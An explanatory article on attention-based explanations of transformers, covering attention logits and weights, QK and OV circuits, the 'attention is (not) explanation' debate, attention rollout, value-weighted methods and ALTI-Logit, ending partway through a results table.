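# Attention-based explanations of transformers and how they compare with mechanistic analyses

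## Attention weights, attention logits and output logits

Attention-based explanation is a family of methods for working out why a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models, produced a particular output. A transformer contains many small units called attention heads, and each head computes weights that set how much information it carries from one word to another. The weights are easy to extract and draw as a heat map over a sentence, so people have often read them as a record of what the model relied on. When Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*, they suggested that it might also be easier to interpret, as a "side benefit", because many of the individual heads they inspected seemed to follow the syntax and meaning of the sentence.

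Mechanistic interpretability, a neighbouring field, has a more demanding aim. Its researchers try to reverse-engineer the network's computation, then test their account by changing the network's internals and measuring the effect on the output. Researchers using the two approaches can study the same attention head on the same sentence and still reach different conclusions, partly because they use different internal numbers. There are several such numbers, and two of them, attention logits and output logits, are both called "logits".

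### One head, one step

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each position in the text then has its own running vector, called the residual stream. Each attention head reads from the residual stream and adds its result back, as does each MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. In the original transformer, the vector had 512 entries, and each attention layer had eight heads that each worked in 64 dimensions.

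Take the prompt "Anna thanked her", with one token per word, and follow a single head at the last position, where the model has to predict what comes next. The head multiplies the residual stream vector at "her" by a learned query matrix, which gives a query. It also multiplies the vectors at all three positions by a key matrix and a value matrix, which gives each position a key and a value. The match between query and key sets how much the head takes from a position, and the value is what it takes. To measure the match, the head computes the dot product of query and key and divides it by a constant:

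zᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √dₖ

Here i is the attending position, j is the position it attends to, and dₖ is the number of entries in each query or key vector. The result, zᵢⱼ, is the attention logit. If the entries of the query and key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance dₖ, so in a 64-dimensional head its typical size is about 8. Vaswani and colleagues divided by the square root of dₖ because they suspected that dot products of that size would push the next operation, the softmax, into a region where its gradients nearly vanish. In a model that generates text from left to right, each head also sets zᵢⱼ to minus infinity whenever j comes after i, so that no position can draw on later words.

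The softmax turns attention logits into attention weights by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Suppose the logits are 2 for "Anna", 1 for "thanked" and 0 for "her". The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights depend only on the differences between the logits (a gap of one always means a ratio of about 2.7), so adding the same number to every logit doesn't change them.

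The head then adds up the three value vectors in those proportions, multiplies the sum by its output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at "her". Vaswani and colleagues wrote the calculation up to the weighted sum, for all positions at once, as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

where Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values as rows. In their presentation a layer joins the results of its heads end to end and applies one large output matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that this is the same arithmetic as giving each head its own block of the matrix and summing the results. That is why it makes sense to talk about what a single head contributed.

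In the standard design, the attention weights of one query sum to one, but in some recent models they do so only if a "sink" is included. OpenAI's GPT-OSS gives each head an extra learned number, a sink logit, which is included in the softmax but belongs to no token. *Heads of Security* (2026) describes how the head then discards the sink's share without rescaling the other weights. With a sink logit of 1, the weights in the example would fall to 0.53, 0.20 and 0.07, about 0.80 in total. A survey, *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), lists MiMo-V2-Flash as another model that puts a learned number per head into the softmax denominator.

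### From the residual stream to a prediction

After the last layer, the residual stream at "her" is the sum of the token's original embedding and everything the heads and MLPs have added there. The model multiplies this vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one set of weights for each token in the vocabulary (about 50,000 tokens in the models Elhage and colleagues studied). The product is a list of output logits, one score per possible next token. Another softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

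Because a matrix acts on a sum term by term, the output logits are themselves a sum. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write them as one term for each head, one for each MLP and one for the original embedding. It is therefore possible to say that a given head added 1.2 to the output logit of "warmly". There is a wrinkle: models normalise the vector before each layer reads it, and again before the unembedding, and the scaling factor depends on the whole vector. Analysts usually treat the factor as a constant for the prompt at hand. (The logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to a vector from the middle of the network, rests on the same additive structure.)

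The inputs to a softmax are usually called logits, and a transformer has two kinds because it has a softmax in every attention head and another at the end. An attention logit belongs to a pair of positions in one head, while an output logit belongs to a word in the vocabulary. The two kinds can also cause different problems during training. Attention logits can grow until a head puts practically all its weight on one position, and normalising the queries and keys prevents this. Output logits can drift to large negative values, which can be corrected with a penalty that keeps the denominator of the final softmax near one. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) reproduced both failures in small models by raising the learning rate.

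Many papers use "logit" without saying which kind they mean. Google's technical report *Gemma 2* (2024) describes capping "logits" at 50 in the attention layers and 30 in the final layer. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) uses "total attention logits" for the heads' summed contribution to the output logits, which score vocabulary tokens, not query-key matches. "Attention score" is also ambiguous. Elhage and colleagues use it for the number before the softmax, while *Transformer with Bidirectional Decoder for Speech Recognition* (2020) uses it for the number after. The full names avoid this ambiguity. An attention logit is the number before a head's softmax, an attention weight is the number after it, and an output logit is the score for a vocabulary token.

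### Where a head attends and what it copies

A head has four learned matrices, and Elhage and colleagues, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, showed that they fall into two pairs. The query and key matrices only ever act together, as a product W_QK, which takes two residual stream vectors and returns their attention logit. This is the QK circuit, and it sets where the head attends. The value and output matrices likewise act only as a product, W_OV. This is the OV circuit, and it sets what the head copies from a position once it attends there. With Aᵢⱼ for the attention weight and xⱼ for the residual stream vector at position j, the head's whole output at position i is

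Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ

An attention weight gives information only about the QK circuit. Two heads with different OV circuits could have identical attention weights on a sentence and push the prediction in opposite directions.

Elhage and colleagues often saw one-layer models make errors that illustrate the separation between a head's QK and OV circuits. Suppose one head helps the model complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit makes "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and its OV circuit makes "keep" raise the output logits for "mind" and "bay". Because what the head copies from "keep" does not depend on which word attended to it, the head must also raise the odds of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

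The split also lets researchers run the model once on a prompt, record all the attention weights, and run it again with the attention weights frozen at those values. In the models that Elhage and colleagues analysed, which had at most two layers and no MLPs, the output logits then become a linear function of the input tokens, which makes them easy to divide into contributions. Freezing the attention weights leaves out the QK circuit, so the result cannot explain why a head attended where it did. MLPs, which hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer, also break the linearity.

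Attention weights are also harder to interpret in deeper layers. In the first layer, the vector at "thanked" represents that word and perhaps its place in the sentence. By the tenth layer, earlier heads may have copied information about "Anna" into it, so a late head that attends to the position of "thanked" might be retrieving information about Anna.

### Description, attribution and intervention

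One candidate for the token after "Anna thanked her" is "warmly". Suppose that full attention to "Anna" by the same head would add 0.5 to the output logit of "warmly", full attention to "thanked" would add 4, and full attention to "her" would subtract 1. Multiplying each value by the token's attention weight gives that token's contribution to the logit through this head.

| Token | Attention logit | Attention weight | Effect on "warmly" at full weight | Contribution to its output logit |
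|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2 | 0.67 | +0.5 | +0.33 |
| thanked | 1 | 0.24 | +4 | +0.98 |
| her | 0 | 0.09 | −1 | −0.09 |

The head attended mostly to "Anna", but most of what it added to "warmly" came from "thanked", which accounts for 0.98 of the head's total of 1.22. Both statements are true. The first is a description, while the second is an attribution, which divides the output among the inputs. Someone who took the attention weights for an attribution would have wrongly named "Anna" as the main contributor.

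We can't infer from either statement what the model would do if something were different. That requires an intervention: we change or remove an internal quantity, let the rest of the computation run, and measure the effect on the output. Suppose we block "thanked" by setting its attention logit to minus infinity. The softmax redistributes the freed weight, raising "Anna" to 0.88 and "her" to 0.12. The head's total drops to 0.32, a fall of 0.90, which is close to the 0.98 attributed to "thanked". If we block "Anna" instead, most of the freed weight goes to "thanked", and the head's total *rises* to 2.66, even though the contribution attributed to "Anna" was positive. Had we frozen the attention weights and deleted only Anna's value vector, the total would have fallen by exactly 0.33. Both are legitimate interventions on the same token, but only the first includes the effect of redistributing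 attention. In a full model, either intervention would also affect later layers, which use this head's output.

Researchers often intervene on whole heads. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes zero ablation, which replaces a head's output with zeros, and mean ablation, which replaces it with the head's average output over a dataset and so is less likely to produce activations that never occur in normal use. Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another.

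*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the statistical distinction between association and intervention to set out what each kind of evidence can support. Its example is a chatbot's refusal of harmful requests. If the activations in some layer predict refusal, that shows only that refusal can be decoded from that layer. If replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses, that shows that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not that the layer is *the* mechanism of refusal or that the effect would carry over to new kinds of prompt.

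An intervention alone does not prove a hypothesis about a mechanism. Kadem and Zheng point out that if two heads do the same job, removing either one changes little, though removing both changes a great deal. Removal can also make a component seem more specific to a behaviour than it is. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) notes that a component may matter for producing fluent text of any sort, in which case removing it will also damage the behaviour under study. For this reason, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) includes control behaviours in its test of whether a component is necessary, sufficient and specific for the behaviour. Published work is often less rigorous. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten mechanistic interpretability papers and found that none had a section dedicated to the assumptions its causal claims needed.

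### Faithfulness and plausibility

A heat map can convince readers without accurately describing the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. They consider it dangerous to confuse the two, and give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that looks sensible but has little to do with how the model made the prediction.

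Asking people to rate explanations cannot measure faithfulness, since people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Showing that people make better decisions with an explanation does not measure faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking heat maps and would do better at their task, even though the highlights would misrepresent how the model worked. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that the interpretability of attention, which some researchers had taken to be built in by design, should be tested like any other claim. A heat map is meant to show that some parts of the input mattered more than others, and one can test this by erasing those parts and checking whether the output changes.

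Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against classifying explanations as either faithful or unfaithful. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so it will always fail on some input. They consider it more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or type of input. There is no agreed way to measure this. Researchers cannot check explanations directly against the model's actual process, so they rely on proxies such as erasure, each with its own assumptions. A recent thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), notes that the conclusions from these proxies can vary between tasks and models.

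## Attention weights read directly as explanations

Many papers had claimed that heavily attended words are the important ones before Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this systematically in *Attention is not Explanation*. They reasoned that if the claim were true, attention weights should roughly agree with other measures of a word's importance, and moving attention to different words should change the output.

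### The 2019 experiments

Most of the models Jain and Wallace studied were bidirectional LSTMs, and none were transformers. A bidirectional LSTM is a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector for each position. In their models, a single attention layer took a weighted average of these vectors, and an output layer turned the average into a prediction. The tasks included judging the sentiment of film reviews, sorting news articles by topic, identifying diabetes from hospital discharge summaries and answering questions about news stories.

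"Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) compares attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how sharply the prediction responds to a small change in the word's input while the attention weights stay fixed, and leave-one-out measures how far the prediction moves when the word is deleted. Agreement between rankings is measured with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Attention's average agreement with gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class, and its agreement with leave-one-out ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. On every dataset but one, leave-one-out agreed better with gradients than with attention.

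Jain and Wallace did not treat either measure as ground truth, and they accepted that long tails of irrelevant words add noise to tau. But when they replaced the LSTM with a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, agreement with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84, a rise that noise can't easily explain. Agreement was probably lower with the LSTM because its vector for a word also contains information about the words around it, so attention to the position of "waste" is partly attention to the surrounding words.

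Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights and kept everything else fixed. For each text, they shuffled the weights among the words 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. They also searched for "adversarial" weights, as different as possible from the originals, that moved the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In one negative film review, the model attended heavily to "waste". They found other weights that emphasised "was" instead and gave the same prediction, and random shuffles typically moved the prediction by only 0.006. They found very different weights with nearly the same prediction for many texts in every dataset. The main exception was the discharge summaries of patients whom the model classed as diabetic. A few words probably settled the diagnosis, and moving attention away from them did change the prediction.

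In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested whether attention weights at least rank the attention layer's own inputs by importance. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the predicted class changed. In their main recurrent models, which attended first to words and then to whole sentences, removing the top-weighted sentence changed the class more often than removing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of test documents, neither removal changed it. Redundancy explains some of this, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences.

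To get around the redundancy, Serrano and Smith removed items in ranked order, starting from the top, until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared ranking by attention with ranking by gradient, which measures how sharply the model's decision responds to each attention weight. In every model whose encoder mixed information between words, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention ranking did. In models with no such encoder, attention did about as well as the gradient or better. Both papers therefore found that attention is a better guide to importance when each vector still represents a single word.

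### "Attention is not not explanation"

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the adversarial ones. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with all its others, but Jain and Wallace bypassed this computation and chose new weights separately for each text. Their success was unsurprising, since an average IMDb film review has 179 tokens, which gave them 179 numbers to adjust to match a single score. They also did not find an alternative model that would produce these weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter further argued that attention can be an explanation without being the only one, so finding a second does not refute the first.

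"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed several tests, the simplest of which was to force a model to attend equally to every word. On two news datasets this barely lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. The adversarial results on those datasets were therefore uninformative, because the models hardly needed learned attention weights. On the diabetes task the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so the attention layer was useful there.

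They also trained a full adversary for each dataset, a single LSTM that learned to match the original model's predictions while attending differently. Its attention weights differed less from the original's than those found in Jain and Wallace's search. On IMDb, the adversary scored 0.906 and the original 0.902, and their attention weights had an average divergence of 0.405, out of a maximum of about 0.69.

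Finally, they gave different sets of attention weights to a much simpler model that processes each word in isolation, and measured how well it did the task with each set. The table shows its F1 scores on two medical tasks and two sentiment tasks (SST uses single sentences from film reviews).

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
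| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model did better with the original LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. It did much worse with the adversary's weights on every dataset except anemia, where Wiegreffe and Pinter think a few telltale words made good weights hard to avoid. This is decent evidence that trained attention picks out words that matter for the task, but weaker evidence about which words the LSTM relied on, because a different model made the predictions in this test.

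Much of the disagreement is about what an explanation is for. If an explanation only has to be plausible, researchers can evaluate attention by asking people, and a rival heat map is no objection. Rival heat maps are a real problem if the explanation has to be faithful, and Wiegreffe and Pinter said that their own adversarial models should make researchers hesitate before treating attention as the one faithful account of a prediction.

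### From recurrent models to transformers

In these recurrent models, one set of attention weights fed almost directly into the output. Transformers have far more sets; BERT-base, a 2018 transformer trained to fill in missing words, has 12 layers of 12 heads and so produces 144 heat maps for each text. The worry that each vector mixes information from several words also applies to transformers, and it grows with each layer. The finding that shuffling the weights is harmless does not automatically apply, because later layers compute their queries and keys from the output of earlier ones. Changing the weights in an early layer may therefore shift the attention in later layers too.

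In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) tested models that included transformers by removing the input with the highest attention weight and checking whether the model became less confident in its answer. If confidence rose instead, that input had been working against the answer. In LXMERT, a transformer that answers questions about images, this happened about 40% of the time with raw attention weights. An attention weight is never negative, so it cannot show whether an input supports or opposes the answer. (In the "Anna thanked her" example, "her" had a positive attention weight but lowered the output logit of "warmly".) Multiplying each weight by its gradient supplies a sign. This cut the failure rate from 31% to 2% and from 28% to 3% on two text datasets, and from 40% to 6% on an image dataset.

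### Attention rollout

Researchers have tried to improve attention weights as explanations, as well as replace them. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) addresses the mixing of information between layers with a method called attention rollout. It treats each attention weight as the proportion of information that moves from one position to another, and traces those proportions back to the input words.

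Let Āₗ be the table of attention weights in layer l, averaged over heads, with one row for each attending position. Each position also keeps its own vector through the residual stream, which rollout represents with the identity matrix I. It gives the two equal shares:

Mₗ = ½Āₗ + ½I

For a model with L layers, rollout multiplies these matrices together:

R = M_L ⋯ M₂M₁

The entry Rᵢⱼ is the share of the final vector at position i that the method traces to input word j. Suppose a two-layer model reads "bad film", and either word can attend to the other.

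| Attending word | Layer 1 weights (bad, film) | M₁ | Layer 2 weights (bad, film) | M₂ | Rollout R = M₂M₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bad | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| film | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.30, 0.70 |

In the last layer, "film" puts 0.8 of its attention on "bad", but rollout assigns "bad" only 0.30 of the result. Rollout gets this total by adding two routes from the input word "bad" to the final vector at "film". The first route stays at the position of "bad" in layer 1 and moves to "film" in layer 2, which gives 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The second moves to "film" in layer 1 and stays there in layer 2, which gives 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The total is well below 0.8 partly because the position of "bad" was already 40% "film" when layer 2 attended to it, and partly because rollout assumes that half of every vector stays where it is.

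Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that they had trained to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each input word in turn and ranked the words by the effect on the prediction. In the last layer, raw attention weights had a rank correlation of 0.29 with this ranking, and rollout had 0.71. Attention flow, a related method that treats the weights as pipe capacities and calculates the maximum flow from each word, reached 0.70. The improvement almost disappeared in a sentiment analysis model adapted from DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, where the correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

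*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) points out that Abnar and Zuidema compared their methods only with raw attention, not with relevance labels from outside the network. In models that generate text from left to right, the methods also give early words too much credit, because more positions can attend to them than to later words. Abnar and Zuidema advised correcting for this before using either method on these models.

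Rollout also uses only attention weights and ignores the MLPs and the OV circuit. It therefore counts two words with the same weight equally, even if the head copies almost nothing from one of them. For this reason, *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats its results as a description of how attention could spread information, which may differ from how the model's vectors change. A later method, ALTI, measures those vectors instead of assuming that the residual stream always contributes half of each layer's output.

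### Weighting by the value vector

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, brought the OV circuit back in. A head adds up one vector per position, and they scored each position by the length of the vector it supplies:

‖Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ‖

A position can have a large attention weight and still contribute almost nothing to the attention output if its transformed value vector is short enough. In BERT, the value also includes a bias term.

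BERT often gives a high attention weight to a token that contributes little to the output. Many of its heads attend heavily to the separator, a special token that marks the end of a passage, yet changing those weights barely affects the model's predictions. Across 992 passages from Wikipedia, Kobayashi and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.69 between the separator's attention weight and the length of its transformed vector, so heads that attended to it more tended to have less to copy from it. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. The heads seem to use the separator as a place to put attention when they have nothing to retrieve, an early example of what researchers now call an attention sink. BERT also reduces the contribution of common words through vector length. Rarer words tended to have longer transformed vectors (a correlation of 0.75), while a word's attention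 weight had almost no relation to how common it was (0.06).

They also tested the method on a German-to-English translation model, where they could check the results against human annotations of which German word corresponds to which English one. In the best layer, switching from weights to vector lengths reduced the alignment error rate from 29.8 to 25.0. Two established alignment programs scored 28.4 and 21.0.

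However, a vector's length has no sign, so the method cannot show whether a word raised or lowered the prediction. In Liu and colleagues' test, the method performed about as badly as raw attention. A long vector may also point in a direction that does not affect the output logit of interest.

### Different weights, same output

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved that a head's output often does not determine its attention weights. For example, if a head's value vectors have only one dimension and three positions have the values 0, 1 and 2, the weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 1, and so do the weights 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Someone who saw only the output could not tell which weights the head had used, and later parts of the model would compute the same result from either set.

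In general, a head attending over n positions has n weights, but its output has at most d independent dimensions, where d is the size of its value vectors. The weights must also sum to one. That leaves at least n − d − 1 directions in which the weights can change without affecting the output. The softmax makes every weight strictly positive, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them all positive. BERT's heads have 64 dimensions, so such directions exist for any text of 66 tokens or more. With 1,000 tokens, there are at least 935 of them.

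Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output, and called the remainder effective attention. In BERT, it was identical to raw attention for texts shorter than 64 tokens, and the two diverged as texts got longer. Effective attention lacked the large peak on the separator token that raw attention has in BERT's middle layers, which fits what Kobayashi and colleagues found by measuring vector lengths. But effective attention can include negative numbers, so its values can't be read as shares of a head's attention.

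Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to the adversarial weights also applies here. The model's QK circuit computes one particular set of weights for each text, and the proof doesn't show that it could have produced the others. The weights are still accurate if the question is where the head attended. But if two sets of weights lead to exactly the same output, the differences between them cannot explain that output.

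### Does a position still stand for its word?

All these methods label each position with the word that was there at the start. Brunner and colleagues tested whether this is still justified in BERT's later layers. They trained a linear map to recover the original word's vector from the vector at the same position in the last layer, and it identified the right word among those in the text 93% of the time. They then used gradients to estimate how much of each vector came from its own word. The median share was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, some other word was the largest contributor at 30% of positions. A vector can therefore keep enough information to identify its word even when most of its content comes from elsewhere. Someone who takes "attends to this position" to mean "uses this word" may misread a heat map of a late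 layer, even if its labels are right.

Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) are more critical in *LLMs Explain't*. They planned to use attention to study how language models represent abstraction, such as the relation between "Labradoodle" and "dog", but abandoned the method after testing its assumptions. By the middle layers, the vector at a position was no longer closely aligned with the word's original embedding. They also shuffled the token embeddings, added noise to the attention logits and swapped positions, and the resulting heat maps still looked linguistically meaningful, so looking meaningful is not evidence that a heat map explains the model.

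They give no figures for either result, so the size of the effects is hard to judge. The first result is also weaker than it seems, because a vector can move far from its original embedding and still contain enough information to identify its word. Brunner and colleagues also found that BERT's vectors drift away from their original embeddings, and that simple matching gets steadily worse after the fourth layer, but their trained map could still recover most of the words.

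*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) offers evidence that late attention weights do contain usable information about individual words. Mihaila trained a small network, ExpNet, to predict which words a person would highlight as the reason for a classification. For each word, ExpNet received 24 numbers from BERT's last layer, which were the attention weights in each of the 12 heads from a special classification token to the word and from the word back to that token. Mihaila trained it on two tasks at a time and tested it on a third. Human annotators highlighted the test texts for all three tasks and the training texts for the hate speech task, while a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, highlighted the training texts for the other two. The table gives F1 scores for ExpNet's agreement with the human highlights in the test texts.

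| Method | Sentiment | Grammar | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Attention rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |
| Best of 12 existing methods | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

ExpNet could hardly have done this unless the positions in BERT's last layer kept some connection with their words. A version that used BERT's last-layer vectors instead of the attention weights did worse on all three tasks. The comparison with other methods is less convincing, because those methods had to highlight a fixed number of words in every text, while ExpNet could vary the number. On the grammar task, choosing words at random beat all 12 of them, and the lower end of ExpNet's confidence interval, 0.389, is barely above the random score. When methods were scored only on how they ranked the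 words, some gradient-based methods did slightly better than ExpNet on grammar and hate speech.

These scores also measure plausibility, in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, because the target is the words people highlighted. Mihaila trained ExpNet only on texts that BERT had classified correctly, where the words a person would rely on and the words BERT relied on are perhaps most likely to match. If BERT classified a text correctly by relying on an irrelevant word, ExpNet's training would still reward it for highlighting the words an annotator chose.

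## ALTI-Logit: dividing an output logit among the input tokens

Attention weights, rollout and vector lengths produce the same heat map whichever word the model goes on to choose. If GPT-2 is choosing between "has" and "have", none of them can show which input words favoured "has". Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) introduced ALTI-Logit in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*. The method divides the output logit of one particular word among the input tokens. Each token receives a positive or negative share, measured in logits, so it can count against the word as well as for it.

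### From an output logit to positions

The method relies on the fact that a word's output logit is a sum of contributions from across the network:

logit_w = u_w · x₀ + Σₗ u_w · aₗ + Σₗ u_w · mₗ

The vector u_w holds the unembedding matrix's weights for word w, x₀ is the last token's original embedding, and aₗ and mₗ are the outputs of layer l's attention block and MLP.

The next step is to split the attention terms. Ferrando and colleagues freeze the attention weights and the scaling factors used in normalisation. Leaving bias terms aside, each attention block is then a sum of one transformed vector per position:

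aₗ = Σⱼ Tₗ(xⱼ), where Tₗ(xⱼ) = Σₕ Aʰⱼ Wʰ_OV xⱼ

Here Aʰⱼ is the attention weight that head h gives to position j, and xⱼ is the normalised vector at that position as it enters the layer. Kobayashi and colleagues had measured the lengths of vectors like these. Multiplying each one by u_w instead gives the number of logits that the position adds to word w in that layer:

gₗⱼ = u_w · Tₗ(xⱼ)

If each position still represented only its original token, adding up these numbers over the layers would give that token's contribution to the logit. Ferrando and colleagues called this simpler version "Logit" and tested it alongside the full method.

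### From positions back to input tokens

By the later layers, however, the vector at each position contains information from several input tokens, so ALTI-Logit needs an estimate of how much each token contributes to each vector. It gets this estimate from ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions), an earlier method that Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà introduced in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022).

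ALTI compares the output of an attention block at position i, written yᵢ, with each of the transformed vectors that sum to it. (The vector for position i itself includes whatever the residual stream carries forward.) The closer a vector is to the output, the larger its share:

cᵢⱼ ∝ max(0, ‖yᵢ‖₁ − ‖yᵢ − Tᵢ(xⱼ)‖₁)

The notation ‖·‖₁ means the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries, and ALTI rescales the results so that the shares at each position sum to one. Suppose three positions supply the vectors (3, 2), (2, 1) and (−1, −1), which sum to (4, 2). The output has length 6, and the three vectors lie at distances of 1, 3 and 8 from it. Subtracting each distance from 6 gives 5, 3 and −2, and the floor at zero raises the −2 to 0, so the shares are 0.625, 0.375 and 0. The third vector points roughly opposite to the output and receives no share, whereas a measure based only on length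 would have given it some. Using absolute values also avoids squaring the entries, which would let a few unusually large dimensions dominate the result.

ALTI multiplies these shares across layers, as rollout does with attention weights, but without rollout's assumption that the residual stream always contributes half. Ferrando and colleagues compared ALTI with other methods on BERT and two related models by deleting the words each method ranked highest and measuring how far the predicted probability fell. ALTI beat the gradient-based methods throughout, though by a clear margin only on longer texts.

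Let Mₗ₋₁(j, s) be the share of input token s in the vector at position j as it enters layer l. The full method then gives token s

Σₗ Σⱼ gₗⱼ Mₗ₋₁(j, s)

logits. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate this with the prediction of "time" after "Once upon a". In one layer, the position of "upon" adds 10 logits to "time" and the position of "a" adds 4. According to ALTI, "upon" makes up 1/2 of the first vector and 1/4 of the second, so it receives 10 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4 = 6 logits. The simpler Logit method would have given it 10. The position of "Once" cannot add to the total for "upon", because the model reads from left to right and that vector contains nothing from later words.

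In this calculation, the 10 and the 4 are exact once the attention weights and scaling factors are frozen, but the 1/2 and the 1/4 are estimates based on a rule about distance. These estimates apply to the vector as a whole, so if a head used only the part of the vector that came from "Once", ALTI-Logit would still credit half of the result to "upon".

The method also leaves the MLP terms undivided. They count towards the output logit, but no input token gets credit for them, so the explanation can miss much of the grammar. Ferrando and colleagues found individual MLP neurons that help produce the right word form, such as one that raises singular nouns over plural ones after "this" or "that". In "William described this", that neuron raises "movie" over "movies", but the method gives "this" no credit for the neuron's contribution.

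### Why "has" and not "have"

Only differences between output logits affect a model's probabilities. An input word that adds 3 to the logits of both "has" and "have" doesn't affect the choice between them, yet it would look important in an explanation of "has" alone. Ferrando and colleagues therefore used contrastive explanations, which Kayo Yin and Graham Neubig proposed in 2022. For each input token, they subtract its contribution to the logit of a rival word, called the foil, from its contribution to the logit of the word the model chose.

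The main example is "A report about the Impressionists", where the next word should be "has" because the verb must agree with "report", not with the nearer plural noun. For GPT-2 Small, ALTI-Logit identified "report" as the word behind the preference for "has" over "have". Three standard methods failed to identify "report", and their results also differed from one another. The explanation depends on the choice of foil. With "have" as the foil, it concerns the choice between singular and plural, while a different verb would bring in meaning as well.

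### Tests on grammar and names

To test the method on more than a few examples, Ferrando and colleagues needed sentences whose relevant words were known in advance. They used nine sets of sentence pairs from BLiMP, where one sentence in each pair is grammatical and the other is not, and Wikipedia sentences that test subject-verb agreement. They also used indirect object identification, a task in which "After Lee and Evelyn went to the lake, Lee gave a grape to" should continue with "Evelyn". They used a rule to mark the relevant words in each sentence, such as the subject of the verb or the earlier mention of "Evelyn".

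The models were three sizes of GPT-2, two of BLOOM and one of OPT, with between 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters. The measure was mean reciprocal rank. A method scores 1 on a sentence if its best-ranked evidence word comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and so on. The baselines were erasure (deleting each word in turn), the size of the gradient, and the gradient multiplied by the input. The table gives some of the results for GPT-2 Small, omitting gradient times input, which was mostly near or below the random score.

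| Test | Average distance to evidence | Random | Erasure | Gradient size | Logit | ALTI-Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "herself" or "himself" | 3.2 | 0.699 | 0.959 | 0.793 | 0.827 | 0.964 |
| Noun after "this" or "these" | 1 | 0.459 | 0.350 | 0.363 | 0.737 | 0.646 |
| "hated by the teachers" or "pie" | 3.3 | 0.381 | 0.492 | 0.751 | 0.386 | 0.499 |
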